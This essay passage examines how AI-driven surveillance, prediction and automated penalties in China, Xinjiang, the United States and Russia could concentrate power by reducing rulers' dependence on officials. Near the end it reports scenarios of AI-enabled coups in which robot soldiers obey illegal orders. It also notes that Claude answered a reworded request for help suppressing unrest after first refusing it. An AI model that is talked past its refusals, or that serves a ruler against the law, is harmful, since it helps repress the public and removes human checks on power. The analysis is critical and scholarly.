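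China's social credit schemes are often less high-tech than they sound. *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that few people on the streets of central Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, had heard of their score, although the local government had spent seven years promoting it. In a nearby village, the newspaper followed Yang Qiuyun, who went round with a pen and paper and gave one neighbour two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. Even without AI, the village had a record on each person and a public board to display it.

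### From recorded acts to predicted ones

In 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral student in law at Sichuan University, warned in a Chinese academic journal that AI could change what these systems measure. UA.News' *Chinese legal scholar* explains that Lin's term "social rating" describes officials using big data and predictive algorithms to turn people's online and offline activities into numbers that help predict their behaviour. Officials can then base decisions on those predictions.

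Lin worries mainly about opacity, discrimination and large-scale surveillance. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* reports his point that a rating may seem to leave a person's legal rights unchanged while affecting how hospitals, lenders and welfare offices treat them. Someone treated worse in this way has no formal penalty to appeal against.

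Lin, who is not a dissident, wrote the study with funding from a project on governance in Sichuan. He also thinks prediction can help people, and points to a platform in Anhui province that combines data from several agencies to find low-income families who may need support. His article warns about where social credit could go. He accepts that the system is fragmented today and does not claim that a national AI score exists.

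The change he describes would remove a limit on officials. Meritown's rules are intrusive, but residents can read them, and an official who wants to punish something new has to add it to the rules. A forecast could draw on hundreds of details that nobody has declared wrong, so a resident could obey every rule and still be rated a risk.

Even good software mostly flags the wrong people when it forecasts rare events. Suppose that in a country of 16 million, one person in a thousand will join an illegal protest next year. A program that correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 14,400 future protesters and about 160,000 people who would not have joined one. Only about one in twelve of the people flagged would be a future protester.

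A bank that was wrong this often would lose customers and might notice its errors, but a government that detains the people on such a list may never discover them. People in detention don't protest, so all 174,000 look like successes. The errors might not matter much to the government if it aims to prevent protest and doesn't care about the innocent.

Several Chinese organisations are trying to build such systems. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent in which Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports of a person's personality traits, long-term emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The patent doesn't explain how to collect data on those influences. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* reports that a university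 in Chongqing has designed cameras and sound sensors for public offices that would warn the police when a petitioner gets upset. A patent is easy to write, and these systems may never come into use.

Geedge Networks is a more serious case because it already sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Human Rights in China (HRIC) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University uncovered documents showing that the company is developing tools to estimate a person's "political risk" before they have done anything in public. LatestLY's *China’s ‘Hydra-Style’ AI Surveillance System Could Predict Future Government Critics*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, adds that Geedge tried to connect people's movements with the films they watch and the books they read. American limits on chip exports may have slowed the work. The documents show what the company wants to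 build, but there is no public evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

### Xinjiang's joined records

Officials in Xinjiang began acting on this kind of suspicion years ago, using fairly crude software. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a study of the phone app that officials used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police data system. The researchers obtained a copy of the app and reverse-engineered it with help from Cure53, a German security firm.

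Officials used the app to enter details about residents, including their height, blood type and the colour of their car. The platform combined these with other data, such as people's phones, vehicles and electricity use, and sent officials instructions through the app to investigate anyone who stood out. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, and having any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp. Some rules were very simple. For example, if the person driving a car wasn't its registered owner, the platform could prompt an officer to find out why.

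Nearly all of this conduct was lawful. Each record was fairly harmless by itself, since an electricity company needs to know how much power a house uses. The records became dangerous when the police combined them and treated anything unusual as a sign of disloyalty. These flags are on the border between records and predictions, because officials used facts about the past to guess who might cause trouble.

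According to a leaked government bulletin in the China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to internment camps, which the government called "education and training", and arrested another 706. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One woman had been detained because she had received four calls from her sister's foreign number.

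The platform produced lists of names, and officials investigated the people listed and chose whom to detain. But with more than 24,000 names in a week, they can't have looked at each case very carefully. The Chinese government says its measures in Xinjiang were lawful and aimed at terrorism.

Much less is known about the platform since then, because no outsider has published a comparable analysis of a newer version of the app. It's uncertain which rules the police use today or whether newer AI has replaced them. The government announced in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", although courts had by then sent many Uyghurs to prison for long terms. The UN human rights office examined the region's surveillance in 2022 and concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

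### Pooled and purchased data in the United States

The United States has long kept government records separate, partly on purpose. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share information about people, and tax records have stronger protection. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to share unclassified records with one another and seeking access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

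Some of the sharing that followed is well documented, mostly because people sued. In April 2025 the tax agency agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it wanted to deport. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the tax agency supplied addresses for about 47,000. That November a federal judge ruled that the handover was probably illegal and suspended it. Litigation continued into 2026.

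The agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, also gave immigration authorities access to data on Medicaid members. A group of states sued, and a judge in San Francisco blocked the transfer of their data. In December 2025 he allowed ICE to have basic details such as addresses and dates of birth, but not medical information. The news site 404 Media obtained a user guide to an ICE tool made by the data company Palantir. According to the guide, the tool uses data from the health department and other sources to map possible targets and estimate how likely each is to live at a given address.

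A third system, SAVE, originally let officials check whether an immigrant qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records and invited states to check their voter lists against it. Texas did so and announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among some 18 million registered voters. County officials looked into the names and found that some of these people had already shown proof of citizenship. A citizen could therefore lose their registration because of a gap in a benefits database if nobody checked.

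Other claims are less certain. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged that members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a poorly protected server. The agency denied that the data had been compromised. In January 2026 the Justice Department made a narrower admission in court, that team members had shared Social Security data through an outside server without approval and that one had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to look for voter fraud. Critics also accuse Palantir of building a master database of Americans, which the company denies. Under its known contracts, Palantir connects databases for particular agencies, and nobody has produced evidence of a single file on every citizen.

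Even without a master file, this pooling concentrates power in the sense used here. An immigration officer who wanted a patient's address once needed the cooperation of a health agency, which had its own rules and could refuse, but an officer with standing access doesn't have to ask. Courts now provide some of that check, but only for people and states that sued, and an order stopping a transfer can't undo what officials have already done with an address.

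Agencies can also buy personal data that they can't easily demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long history of someone's movements from their phone company. Data brokers sell similar histories gathered from phone apps, and government lawyers have argued that buying them isn't a search. ICE has contracts for software that searches this kind of location data.

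Customs and Border Protection bought flight records from the Airlines Reporting Corporation, a company owned by major American airlines. The records included names, itineraries and payment details that passengers had given to book their flights. The contract barred the agency from revealing the source of the records. After journalists exposed the programme in 2025 and members of Congress objected, the company said it would shut it down.

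## Judgement and sanction: who is penalised, and who decides

A camera alert or a file does not harm a person until someone acts on it. The argument's third premise is that people can be judged and penalised without an official deciding each case. This has happened for years in a few areas, mostly where the rule is simple and the penalty is small.

### Facts, rules and penalties

A judgement involves finding the facts, applying a rule to them and choosing a penalty. Judging speeding cases is easy to automate because all three steps are simple. A camera measures a car at 46 miles an hour, a program compares that with a limit of 30, and a fixed fine follows.

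An illegal protest is much harder to judge. Software can count forty people in a square, but it also has to work out whether they are protesting or waiting for a bus. The law may exempt some gatherings. The penalty could range from a warning to years in prison, and a judge would normally consider what each person did before choosing. Unlike older software, newer models can attempt all of this, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide.

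Software can have three degrees of influence over a decision. It *advises* if an official makes the decision and can freely ignore the software's advice. It *decides by default* if its answer takes effect unless an official objects. It *decides alone* if no official looks at the case before the penalty begins, even if someone may hear an appeal later.

How much say an official has in practice depends on how much trouble they get into by disagreeing with the system. In Xinjiang, early versions of the police data platform wrongly classed some people as high risk because of errors and glitches. Ryan and colleagues report that police had orders to follow it without question. An officer still made each arrest, but under those orders the platform's classifications were hardly advisory.

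### AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons

China has gone further than any other country in using AI in criminal justice, according to Ryan and colleagues, who traced its use there from street cameras to prisons. They relied mainly on state media, procurement documents and agencies' own announcements, and did not test most of the claims in them. They warn that agencies and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate. The systems they describe are at very different stages.

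| System | What the software does | Who decides | Status in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiang town platform, Shanghai | Spots illegal parking and street trading, raises alarms about crowds | Unclear | Ordered in 2023, with automatic enforcement as a stated aim |
| 206 System, Shanghai | Checks evidence, assesses grounds for arrest, rates a suspect's "social danger" | Police, prosecutors and judges | In use since 2019 |
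| Shanghai prosecutors' language models | Recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek | Prosecutor, who must justify disagreeing | In use |
| Anhui case-handling system | Helps review theft, injury, traffic accident and dangerous driving cases | Prosecutor | In use since April 2025 |
| Jiangsu case-handling system | Proposes sentences, drafts approvals for arrests | Prosecutor | Earlier version in use by 2016, upgrade out to tender in December 2024 |
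| Shenzhen trial system | Drafts judgments from what the judge has confirmed | Judge | Announced in 2024, for civil and commercial cases only |
| Fujian prisons | Profiles prisoners and predicts their behaviour | Prison staff | Under construction in March 2025 |

Police have used AI longest to find facts. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. People had already decided to look for him before the software identified him.

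The Zhangjiang platform is the only system in the table that might decide without a human. According to its procurement document, it will "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law" against minor nuisances such as badly parked bicycles. Ryan and colleagues could not establish what this means in practice. They suggest that drones might issue tickets, or that the system might find a car's owner and send a fine. Many countries already have similar systems for speeding.

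iFlyTek's 206 System affects more serious decisions. Two academics with inside access studied its data from 2018 to 2021. They found that it used more than 50 variables to help decide whether to detain or release a suspect before trial. These included factors a judge would expect, such as the severity of the alleged crime and whether the suspect had confessed, but also the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. A poor man with a bad credit record could therefore look more dangerous than a rich man accused of the same crime. The software also learned from past cases, so it may repeat any prejudices the police and courts had.

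The defence can do little about this. Prosecutors told defendants only the final recommendation, not the data behind it, how the model worked or how accurate it was. The government is promoting AI for prosecutors and courts but making no comparable effort for defence lawyers.

Prosecutors in Shanghai must justify choosing probation over a recommended prison term, and they must also justify dropping a case the model recommends prosecuting. The approval form then goes to a senior official. This makes the model's recommendation close to a default decision, because a busy prosecutor who privately thinks a case is weak has to spend time and attract attention to drop it. Anhui's system reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent. That is good if the saving comes from paperwork, but if prosecutors are reading less of the evidence, they will be less able to tell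 when to disagree with the system.

Some prisons use AI to judge people who are already locked up. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face-recognition roll call flags prisoners who seem angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. One supplier, Tipsoft Technology, advertises scores for how dangerous, "vicious" and hard to reform a prisoner is. Such a score can change how staff treat a prisoner who has broken no rule. State media claimed in 2023 that China had more than 100 "smart prisons", but the label covers everything from location tracking to emotion reading.

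Similar tools in other countries raise fewer political concerns. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak adopted software that recommends sentences, and Brazilian courts have developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs to deal with their caseloads. The available evidence suggests that software in China finds many of the facts, drafts some of the legal reasoning and recommends some of the penalties, while officials still formally decide serious cases.

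### Russia's draft register

Russia has automated more of the process from record to penalty, using rules simple enough not to need AI. Its electronic draft register holds information on men liable for military service, sends them summonses and helps restrict their rights if they don't turn up.

Many state bodies supply the register's records. Russia's law on military duty, as amended in April 2023, requires investigators to report criminal cases that they open or close against these men. Courts must report convictions within two weeks, and health authorities, universities and the election commission must also supply data. The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025) adds that the register includes addresses, employers, tax filings and pension records. Under Government Decree 506 of April 2024, the system can use such data to keep a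 man's details current, and can automatically add some men to the military rolls.

An electronic summons counts as delivered seven days after it appears in the register, even if the man never opens it. Accounts differ on when he is barred from leaving Russia. EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses* dates the ban from the day the summons enters the register, while The Moscow Times dates it from the end of the seven days.

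A man who hasn't appeared 20 days after the date on his summons can lose the right to drive, take out a loan, register property or a vehicle, or set up as a sole trader. Under Interior Ministry Order 426 of June 2023, the driving ban follows from a decision recorded in the register.

All three parts of the judgement are simple here. The fact is a status such as "Citizen failed to appear", the rule is a count of days, and the law lists the penalties in advance. No one has to ask whether the man was ill or abroad, or had already been to the office.

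These measures also let the state avoid a trial. In 2022 a man who ignored a mobilisation summons for the war in Ukraine risked a fine of at most 3,000 roubles. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) reports that the maximum is now 30,000 roubles (a few hundred dollars) and that ignoring such a summons is still not a crime. The law describes the newer restrictions, which include bans on leaving the country and driving, as temporary measures to make people appear. Meduza thinks the authorities mean to use them in a mobilisation too, although the law does not mention one. The bans may well put more pressure on a man than a fine he can pay.

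#### How it works in practice

The authorities officially launched the register nationwide in May 2025, but at the end of that year experts were still debating how much of it worked, according to Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025). Rights groups have since found cases of each kind of restriction. A man in Kaliningrad ignored a summons to "clarify data" and automatically received a whole set of penalties 20 days later. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, describes this as the first known case of its kind.

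The automation is patchy. Between 18 and 31 August 2026, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia contacted Idite Lesom, an exiled group that helps men avoid the army. UNN's *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country* reports that 50 got out and 23 did not. These men chose to contact the group, so the figures don't measure the share of all conscripts that the border service stops. Some of the men saw the ban appear only while they were going through passport control.

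A mistake in the register can be hard to correct. On 2 September 2026, border officers in Krasnodar stopped a 24-year-old reservist who was trying to fly abroad. According to the register, he had failed to answer a summons in November 2025. He says he went to the enlistment office and that staff there put a mobilisation order in his military ID. He learned of the ban at the airport, then found that the online service wouldn't let him download the document with the number of the decision against him. The Insider reports that the enlistment office imposed the ban, so software did not decide alone, but an official seems to have relied on a false database entry, with the same result.

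Dagens' *Putin blocks men from leaving Russia in desperate search for more soldiers* reports that a man can get the travel ban lifted only by going to an enlistment office in person, which is what the ban is meant to make him do.

Like a blacklist's, these penalties spread when more organisations consult the same records. Belarus shares a database with Russia, and in April 2026 officers at Minsk airport stopped a Russian on his way to Georgia and Armenia. Lawyers called it the first such case, according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026). Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026) reports that rights groups have heard of notaries who won't let these men appoint someone to represent them at an enlistment office unless they prove they have no summons pending. Russia's Interior Ministry may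 also refuse passport applications from men without a military ID, according to Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026).

### Why errors may not stop a repressive government

People often object that a system which makes this many mistakes would be useless. Whether that is true depends on what its controller wants.

Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 members of a banned opposition network, and the police have software that flags 99 per cent of members and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 members and 99,990 other people, so about 1 per cent of the people flagged would be members.

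As with the forecasts of future protesters, nearly everyone on the list is innocent, so it would be a poor way to investigate a crime. But if the government punishes everyone on it, joining the network still raises a person's chance of punishment from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

These errors weaken the deterrent by only 2 per cent. If the system detects a share *d* of members and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, and the punishment inflicts harm *P*, then joining adds (*d* − *f*) × *P* to the harm a person can expect. Here that is 0.98*P*, compared with 1.00*P* for a system that makes no mistakes.

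A government may even prefer a system that punishes more innocent people. Suppose the police could set the software more cautiously, so that it detected 60 per cent of members and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other people. It would then flag about 1,600 people, of whom 600 would be members. A government that cared about innocent people would prefer this setting, because it would punish about 1,000 of them by mistake instead of 100,000. But the deterrent would fall to about 0.60*P, so a government that cared only about obedience would choose the less cautious setting.

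This result assumes the software can find 99 per cent of an opposition network, and no public evidence suggests that any government can do that. The cost of punishment also limits the result, since jailing 101,000 people out of 10 million would mean an imprisonment rate nearly twice that of the United States. A travel ban costs almost nothing per person once a register exists, so errors are much less of a burden to a government that uses automatic restrictions.

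Repetition matters even more. If the police run the software every month and its errors are independent, a loyal citizen has an 11 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged within a year and a 70 per cent chance within ten years. Obedience then offers little protection. In practice, the software would probably flag the same people repeatedly, because they have an odd routine or a cousin abroad. Those people would have little to lose by joining the opposition, and their families would know that they had done nothing wrong. A government that wants obedience has to make sure most people feel safe when they obey.

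### Who chooses which cases proceed

Accurate detection causes a different problem when it finds more offences than the courts can hear. Suppose cameras in a city of one million people correctly record one minor offence per resident per month, such as jaywalking or speeding. That makes 12 million offences a year. If the courts can hear 60,000 cases a year, someone has to choose one offence in every 200. Because nearly everyone has committed an offence, the written law no longer settles who gets punished, and that power passes to whoever picks the cases.

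Accurate detection makes selective enforcement easier because it gives police and prosecutors more people to choose from. They have always had to choose whom to pursue, but they had fewer options when they detected few offences.

American law allows wide use of this power. Police can arrest someone only with *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed an offence. The Supreme Court has held that a traffic stop can be lawful whatever the officer's real motive (*Whren v. United States*, 1996), and that police may arrest a driver for a seat-belt offence that carries only a fine (*Atwater v. City of Lago Vista*, 2001). Tokson points out that an arrest also lets officers search the person, their car and, to a more limited extent, their home. Police could therefore use a recorded case of jaywalking to search a critic whom they had no other grounds to investigate.

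Discrimination law still forbids selecting people by race, and American courts will in principle hear a claim that a prosecutor chose someone for their political views. To win, a defendant normally has to show that the authorities spared similar people. A full police record of everyone's offences would be excellent evidence of this, but the defendant usually wouldn't have access to it.

### Charging critics with ordinary crimes

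Charging a critic with an ordinary crime can also turn people against them. In *Disguised Repression* (Journal of Politics, January 2026), Pan, Xu and Xu use "blatant repression" for charging opponents over their activism and "disguised repression" for charging them with an unrelated crime such as tax evasion. The charge may well be true, and they point out that real offences serve a government better than invented ones because nobody can expose the charges as false.

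In 2022, researchers ran an online experiment with 1,065 people in China, chosen to resemble the urban population. Everyone read criticism of the government by an unnamed public figure. A control group read nothing more. The others also read that a court had jailed the critic for three years for one of three offences: spreading harmful information, tax evasion, or soliciting prostitutes and group sex.

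All three charges reduced support for the critic, but the tax and sex charges reduced it more than the political one. They also made people more supportive of the arrest and less willing to express solidarity on social media. Respondents generally believed the charges, with 89 per cent either neutral or leaning towards guilt (5 or more on a scale from 0 to 10). Some may have hidden their real views, though reminding half of the sample that their answers were anonymous made no significant difference.

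Pan and colleagues also tested whether the charges served as a warning to other critics. Among 307 respondents with relatively relaxed moral standards who said they criticised policies online, reading about the prostitution charge made people more likely to defend the government when asked sensitive questions. The tax charge had no clear effect. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because the subgroup was small and relied on people describing themselves as critics.

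To see whether the pattern appears outside a survey, the researchers collected 13.7 million posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about 28 critics whom the authorities arrested before or during a crackdown in 2013. Eleven of the critics faced nonpolitical charges and 17 faced political ones. A language model classified each post as supporting or opposing the critic.

| Charge | Supportive before arrest | Supportive after | Hostile before | Hostile after |
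|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpolitical | 40% | 28% | 16% | 51% |
| Political | 42% | 58% | 21% | 19% |

On Weibo, political charges came with more support for the critics, while nonpolitical charges came with a surge of hostility. But the critics whom the authorities accused of nonpolitical crimes tended to be much better known, and state television broadcast a confession by one of the most famous, the investor Charles Xue. Some of the hostility could come from that publicity. Censors may also have deleted posts before the data company saved them. Pan and colleagues use the Weibo data only to check that the experiment resembles real life, not to prove cause and effect.

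Pan and colleagues expect governments to save disguised repression for people with large followings, because finding a believable crime takes time. The study does not examine AI, but software that can search years of payments, messages and travel records could reduce that time, making it almost as easy to find an offence for a local organiser as for a celebrity.

Making searches easier might also make the tactic less effective. It relies on people trusting the courts, and 85 per cent of Chinese respondents to a 2018 survey did. If every critic were found to have evaded tax, people might begin to suspect the charges. Pan and colleagues expect the tactic to work less well in a polarised country, where the accused's supporters would doubt the charge from the start.

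### The case for automatic enforcement

Some of these problems come from human discretion, so one answer is to remove it. If a machine penalised every offence in the same way, nobody could single out a critic. This argument is serious because discretion has a bad record.

Automation could make treatment more equal. Ryan and colleagues note that a court in Shandong adopted sentencing software in 2006 because sentences for similar crimes varied widely. Speed cameras don't take a driver's race or personal connections into account. Automatic enforcement also removes many opportunities for bribery, because drivers aren't stopped by an officer who could ask for cash.

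Automated traffic enforcement could also save lives. In 2021 The New York Times reported that, over five years, American police had killed more than 400 drivers and passengers who had no gun or knife and weren't being pursued for a violent crime. Sending fines by post would have avoided at least the stops that began with a traffic offence. The American law professor Elizabeth Joh argued in 2007 that automating traffic enforcement would remove the pretext officers use to stop people they want to search.

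I would expect most people to prefer a well-run speed camera to a corrupt traffic policeman, and they would be right.

Someone still has to write the rule, and even a speed limit leaves a lot to decide. In an experiment described in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the same data from a real car journey and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide how much speeding to tolerate and whether to count a long stretch of it as one offence or hundreds. A programmer makes these choices for every driver at once, rather than one driver at a time as a police officer does, and often without publishing them.

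Someone also chooses where to point the cameras. ProPublica found in 2022 that Chicago's traffic cameras ticketed households in mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes at about twice the rate of those in white areas. The cameras applied the same limit to everyone, but some neighbourhoods have more wide, fast roads, which encourage speeding.

Exceptions matter even more in politics. Russian law defers military service for sitting members of parliament and registered election candidates, which is partly why the election commission must send their names to the draft register. That exception is public and easy to defend, but a hidden one would be just as easy to program. For example, a list of number plates exempt from fines could protect a ruler's friends without any officer having to ignore their offences.

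Bribes can move to the people who buy and run the system. John Bills, a Chicago transport official, took bribes for years to steer contracts to Redflex, the city's red-light camera supplier, and received a ten-year prison sentence in 2016. Tokson expects corruption to get worse where an official controls automated enforcement and few people are around to notice. He also argues that better surveillance may make a dictatorship less violent, because it can stop unrest before people protest, but that it also helps the dictator stay in power.

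The case for automation is strongest where the rule is narrow and public, the penalty is small and an independent court can hear an appeal. It is much weaker when one person controls the rules, the exceptions and the appeals.

### Room to break the law

Even perfectly equal enforcement might be harmful. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013) that people often learn that a law is wrong by breaking it. Several American states legalised marijuana after many of their residents had used it illegally and seen that little harm followed. Gay couples lived together for decades in places where sex between them was a crime, and their neighbours got to know them. If the police had caught every offence from the beginning, few neighbours would have had the chance to know such couples.

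Civil disobedience also depends on some leeway in enforcement. People who openly break an unjust law often expect to be arrested, but they first need time to meet and plan. A system that penalised each of them separately at the first small breach could prevent the public confrontation they wanted.

In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant defended strict enforcement, saying he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed. Lax enforcement can keep a bad law on the books, because the law never affects comfortable people and the police can still use it against those they dislike. If camera footage led to a fine for every legislator who jaywalked, the legislature would probably change the law quickly.

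Grant's method of strict enforcement works only if voters or legislators suffer from the law and can repeal it. In a democracy, it works well for a law against jaywalking but badly for a law against a small minority, because most people never break that law and may not care who does. Under a ruler who answers to nobody, people have no way to change a law even when strict enforcement gives them a reason to want it changed.

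## How control of the system reduces dependence on other people

According to the argument's fourth premise, whoever controls an automated system needs the help of fewer people, so they have fewer people to persuade, pay or fear. Without this reduction, surveillance does little to concentrate power. A government that reads everyone's messages but needs ten thousand willing officials to act on them is better informed, but those officials can still stop it by refusing.

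### Why rulers need people

A ruler needs other people to guard borders, search flats and arrest crowds. The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that the governed are always stronger than those who govern them, so every government depends on opinion. He added that even a sultan who treats his subjects like animals has to keep the good opinion of his guards.

People who work for a ruler can refuse an order. In 1942 Norway's pro-Nazi government told teachers to join a new union it controlled, and most of the country's 12,000 or so teachers refused. The government arrested about a thousand of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but it eventually gave up and let them go home. Staff can also leak evidence, as a Syrian military photographer code-named Caesar did in 2013 when he smuggled out more than 50,000 photographs, many of them showing people who had died in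 government detention.

Officials can also do the work slowly and badly. René Carmille ran France's statistical service during the German occupation, when a census asked people whether they were Jewish. The writer Edwin Black argues that Carmille deliberately kept the answers off his punch cards, though historians disagree about how much of the delay in the work he intended. The Germans arrested him in 1944 for his work in the Resistance, and he died in Dachau.

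Officials can use the same methods to resist a good order. In the American South, many delayed for years after courts ordered them to desegregate schools.

### Whom a ruler has to keep loyal

Some of these people matter to a ruler much more than others. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, 2003) uses the term *selectorate* for everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and *winning coalition* for the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, and a few hundred generals, party bosses and executives of state-owned companies in a dictatorship.

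A leader with a large coalition can't afford to bribe every member, so he provides cheaper benefits that everyone shares, such as good roads. A leader with a small coalition can pay its members directly, and they have a strong reason to stay loyal. Suppose a coalition of 500 is drawn from a selectorate of one million. If a rival took power and chose a new coalition at random, each current member would have a one in 2,000 chance of a place. If a place is worth $200,000 a year, a member who helps the rival can expect an average of only $100 a year. The rival can promise more, but nobody can make him keep the promise.

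On this theory, automation shrinks the coalition only when it replaces someone the ruler couldn't already do without. A general belongs to the coalition if his troops would follow him into a revolt, but a border guard doesn't, because he is easy to replace. Software that replaces border guards therefore mostly saves wages, while machines that replaced the general's troops would remove his power to block the ruler's decisions. The theory is less useful for explaining what happened in Norway, where the government could have replaced any one teacher but couldn't have replaced almost all of them at once.

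A smaller coalition also carries a risk for the ruler. If ten people can run the state, a rival can take it over with only those ten, or with ten others who have the right passwords. The evidence for the theory is mixed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone found in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy.

Rulers also have to worry about their own spies. *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), by the political scientist Sheena Greitens, covers Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule. Greitens found that rulers who mainly feared a coup split their security services into rival agencies and staffed them from a narrow, trusted group. No single chief could then overthrow the ruler, but the agencies hoarded information, duplicated one another's work and knew little about ordinary people. They also used more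 violence, because they were bad at identifying opponents. After Chiang Kai-shek's government unified Taiwan's services in the 1950s, violence fell as the services got better at choosing targets.

China may be trying to avoid this trade-off. RAND's *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, a 2026 study by Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei, finds that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but left the work to a fragmented set of police, intelligence, paramilitary and disciplinary bodies. AI platforms are meant to let the central leadership see more and act earlier without reorganising those bodies. By Greitens's reasoning, that would give Xi some of the benefits of a unified secret police without creating a chief powerful enough to threaten him. Some of the platforms look for corruption, so the leadership can use them to watch its own officials as well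 as the public.

RAND's researchers worked from professional journals and planning documents written inside the security services. These sources are good evidence of what Chinese officials want from AI but weaker evidence that the platforms work.

### Fewer, more obedient and cheaper

Tokson describes three ways automated policing helps a would-be autocrat. It reduces the number of people a commander has to win over, substitutes obedient machines for people who might hesitate, and makes pervasive surveillance cheap.

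A reduced need for police staff is already partly visible in China, where forces that bought AI later hired fewer people. Tokson thinks this reduced need could matter in a single town as well as a whole country.

Lower costs can also reduce a ruler's dependence on people outside the government. Rulers who need a lot of money have often had to bargain for it. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for 11 years, then recalled it in 1640 because he couldn't otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. A ruler who spends less on policing has less need to bargain for money.

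Tokson illustrates the second mechanism, obedience, with an example from Seoul. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, he pulled it free and pointed it at her. She asked whether he wasn't ashamed, and he backed away. Within about three hours of the declaration, the legislators inside voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

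Tokson argues that an automated force would have obeyed Yoon's orders because machines feel no shame. No army is known to have robots that could have cleared that building on their own, so this is a claim about future weapons. But surveillance also played a part that night. Hong Jang-won, then deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that the military's counterintelligence commander read him a list of politicians over the phone and asked for help finding them. Hong said he thought the request was mad and did nothing about it. The commander has disputed parts of Hong's account. If the commander had been able to type the names into a location system himself, he would not have needed Hong's help. Software that can locate people this way is much closer to existing technology than a robot soldier is.

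Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. If AI could do all of those jobs, a leader could have a workforce loyal only to him. Strikes would then lose most of their force, and he could even replace the people who had helped him take power.

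AI systems probably won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But leaders may press for personal loyalty instead, and a system's instructions may be vague on the most important points. In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots then obey an illegal order.

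All of this depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning, and that governments and armies have deployed in important positions. Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it was writing. Today's models are far from perfectly obedient. Claude, for example, refused one request for help with suppressing unrest, then answered a reworded version. Whether later systems refuse illegal orders more or less reliably will depend on the people who train them.

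### A thousand people or fifty

A ruler's order might be much more likely to succeed if it needs fewer people, even if none of them becomes more obedient. If the order works only when everyone involved complies, and each person independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of success with *n* people is 0.995 to the power *n*. That is 0.7 per cent for an order that needs 1,000 people and 78 per cent for one that needs 50.

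The result depends heavily on both assumptions.

| Assumptions | 1,000 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must comply, and each person decides independently | 0.7% | 78% |
| Everyone must comply, but refusals cluster in crises | 86% | 95% |
| Up to one person in 20 may refuse, and each decides independently | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

In the second row, each person still refuses 0.5 per cent of the time on average. But the chance of refusal is only 0.01 per cent in 19 situations out of 20, and about 9.8 per cent in the remaining one, perhaps because the order is to fire on a crowd. A large staff then obeys nearly as reliably as a small one on ordinary days, and both almost always fail in a crisis. The third row allows for the fact that rulers can usually manage without a few people, and cutting the staff then makes practically no difference.

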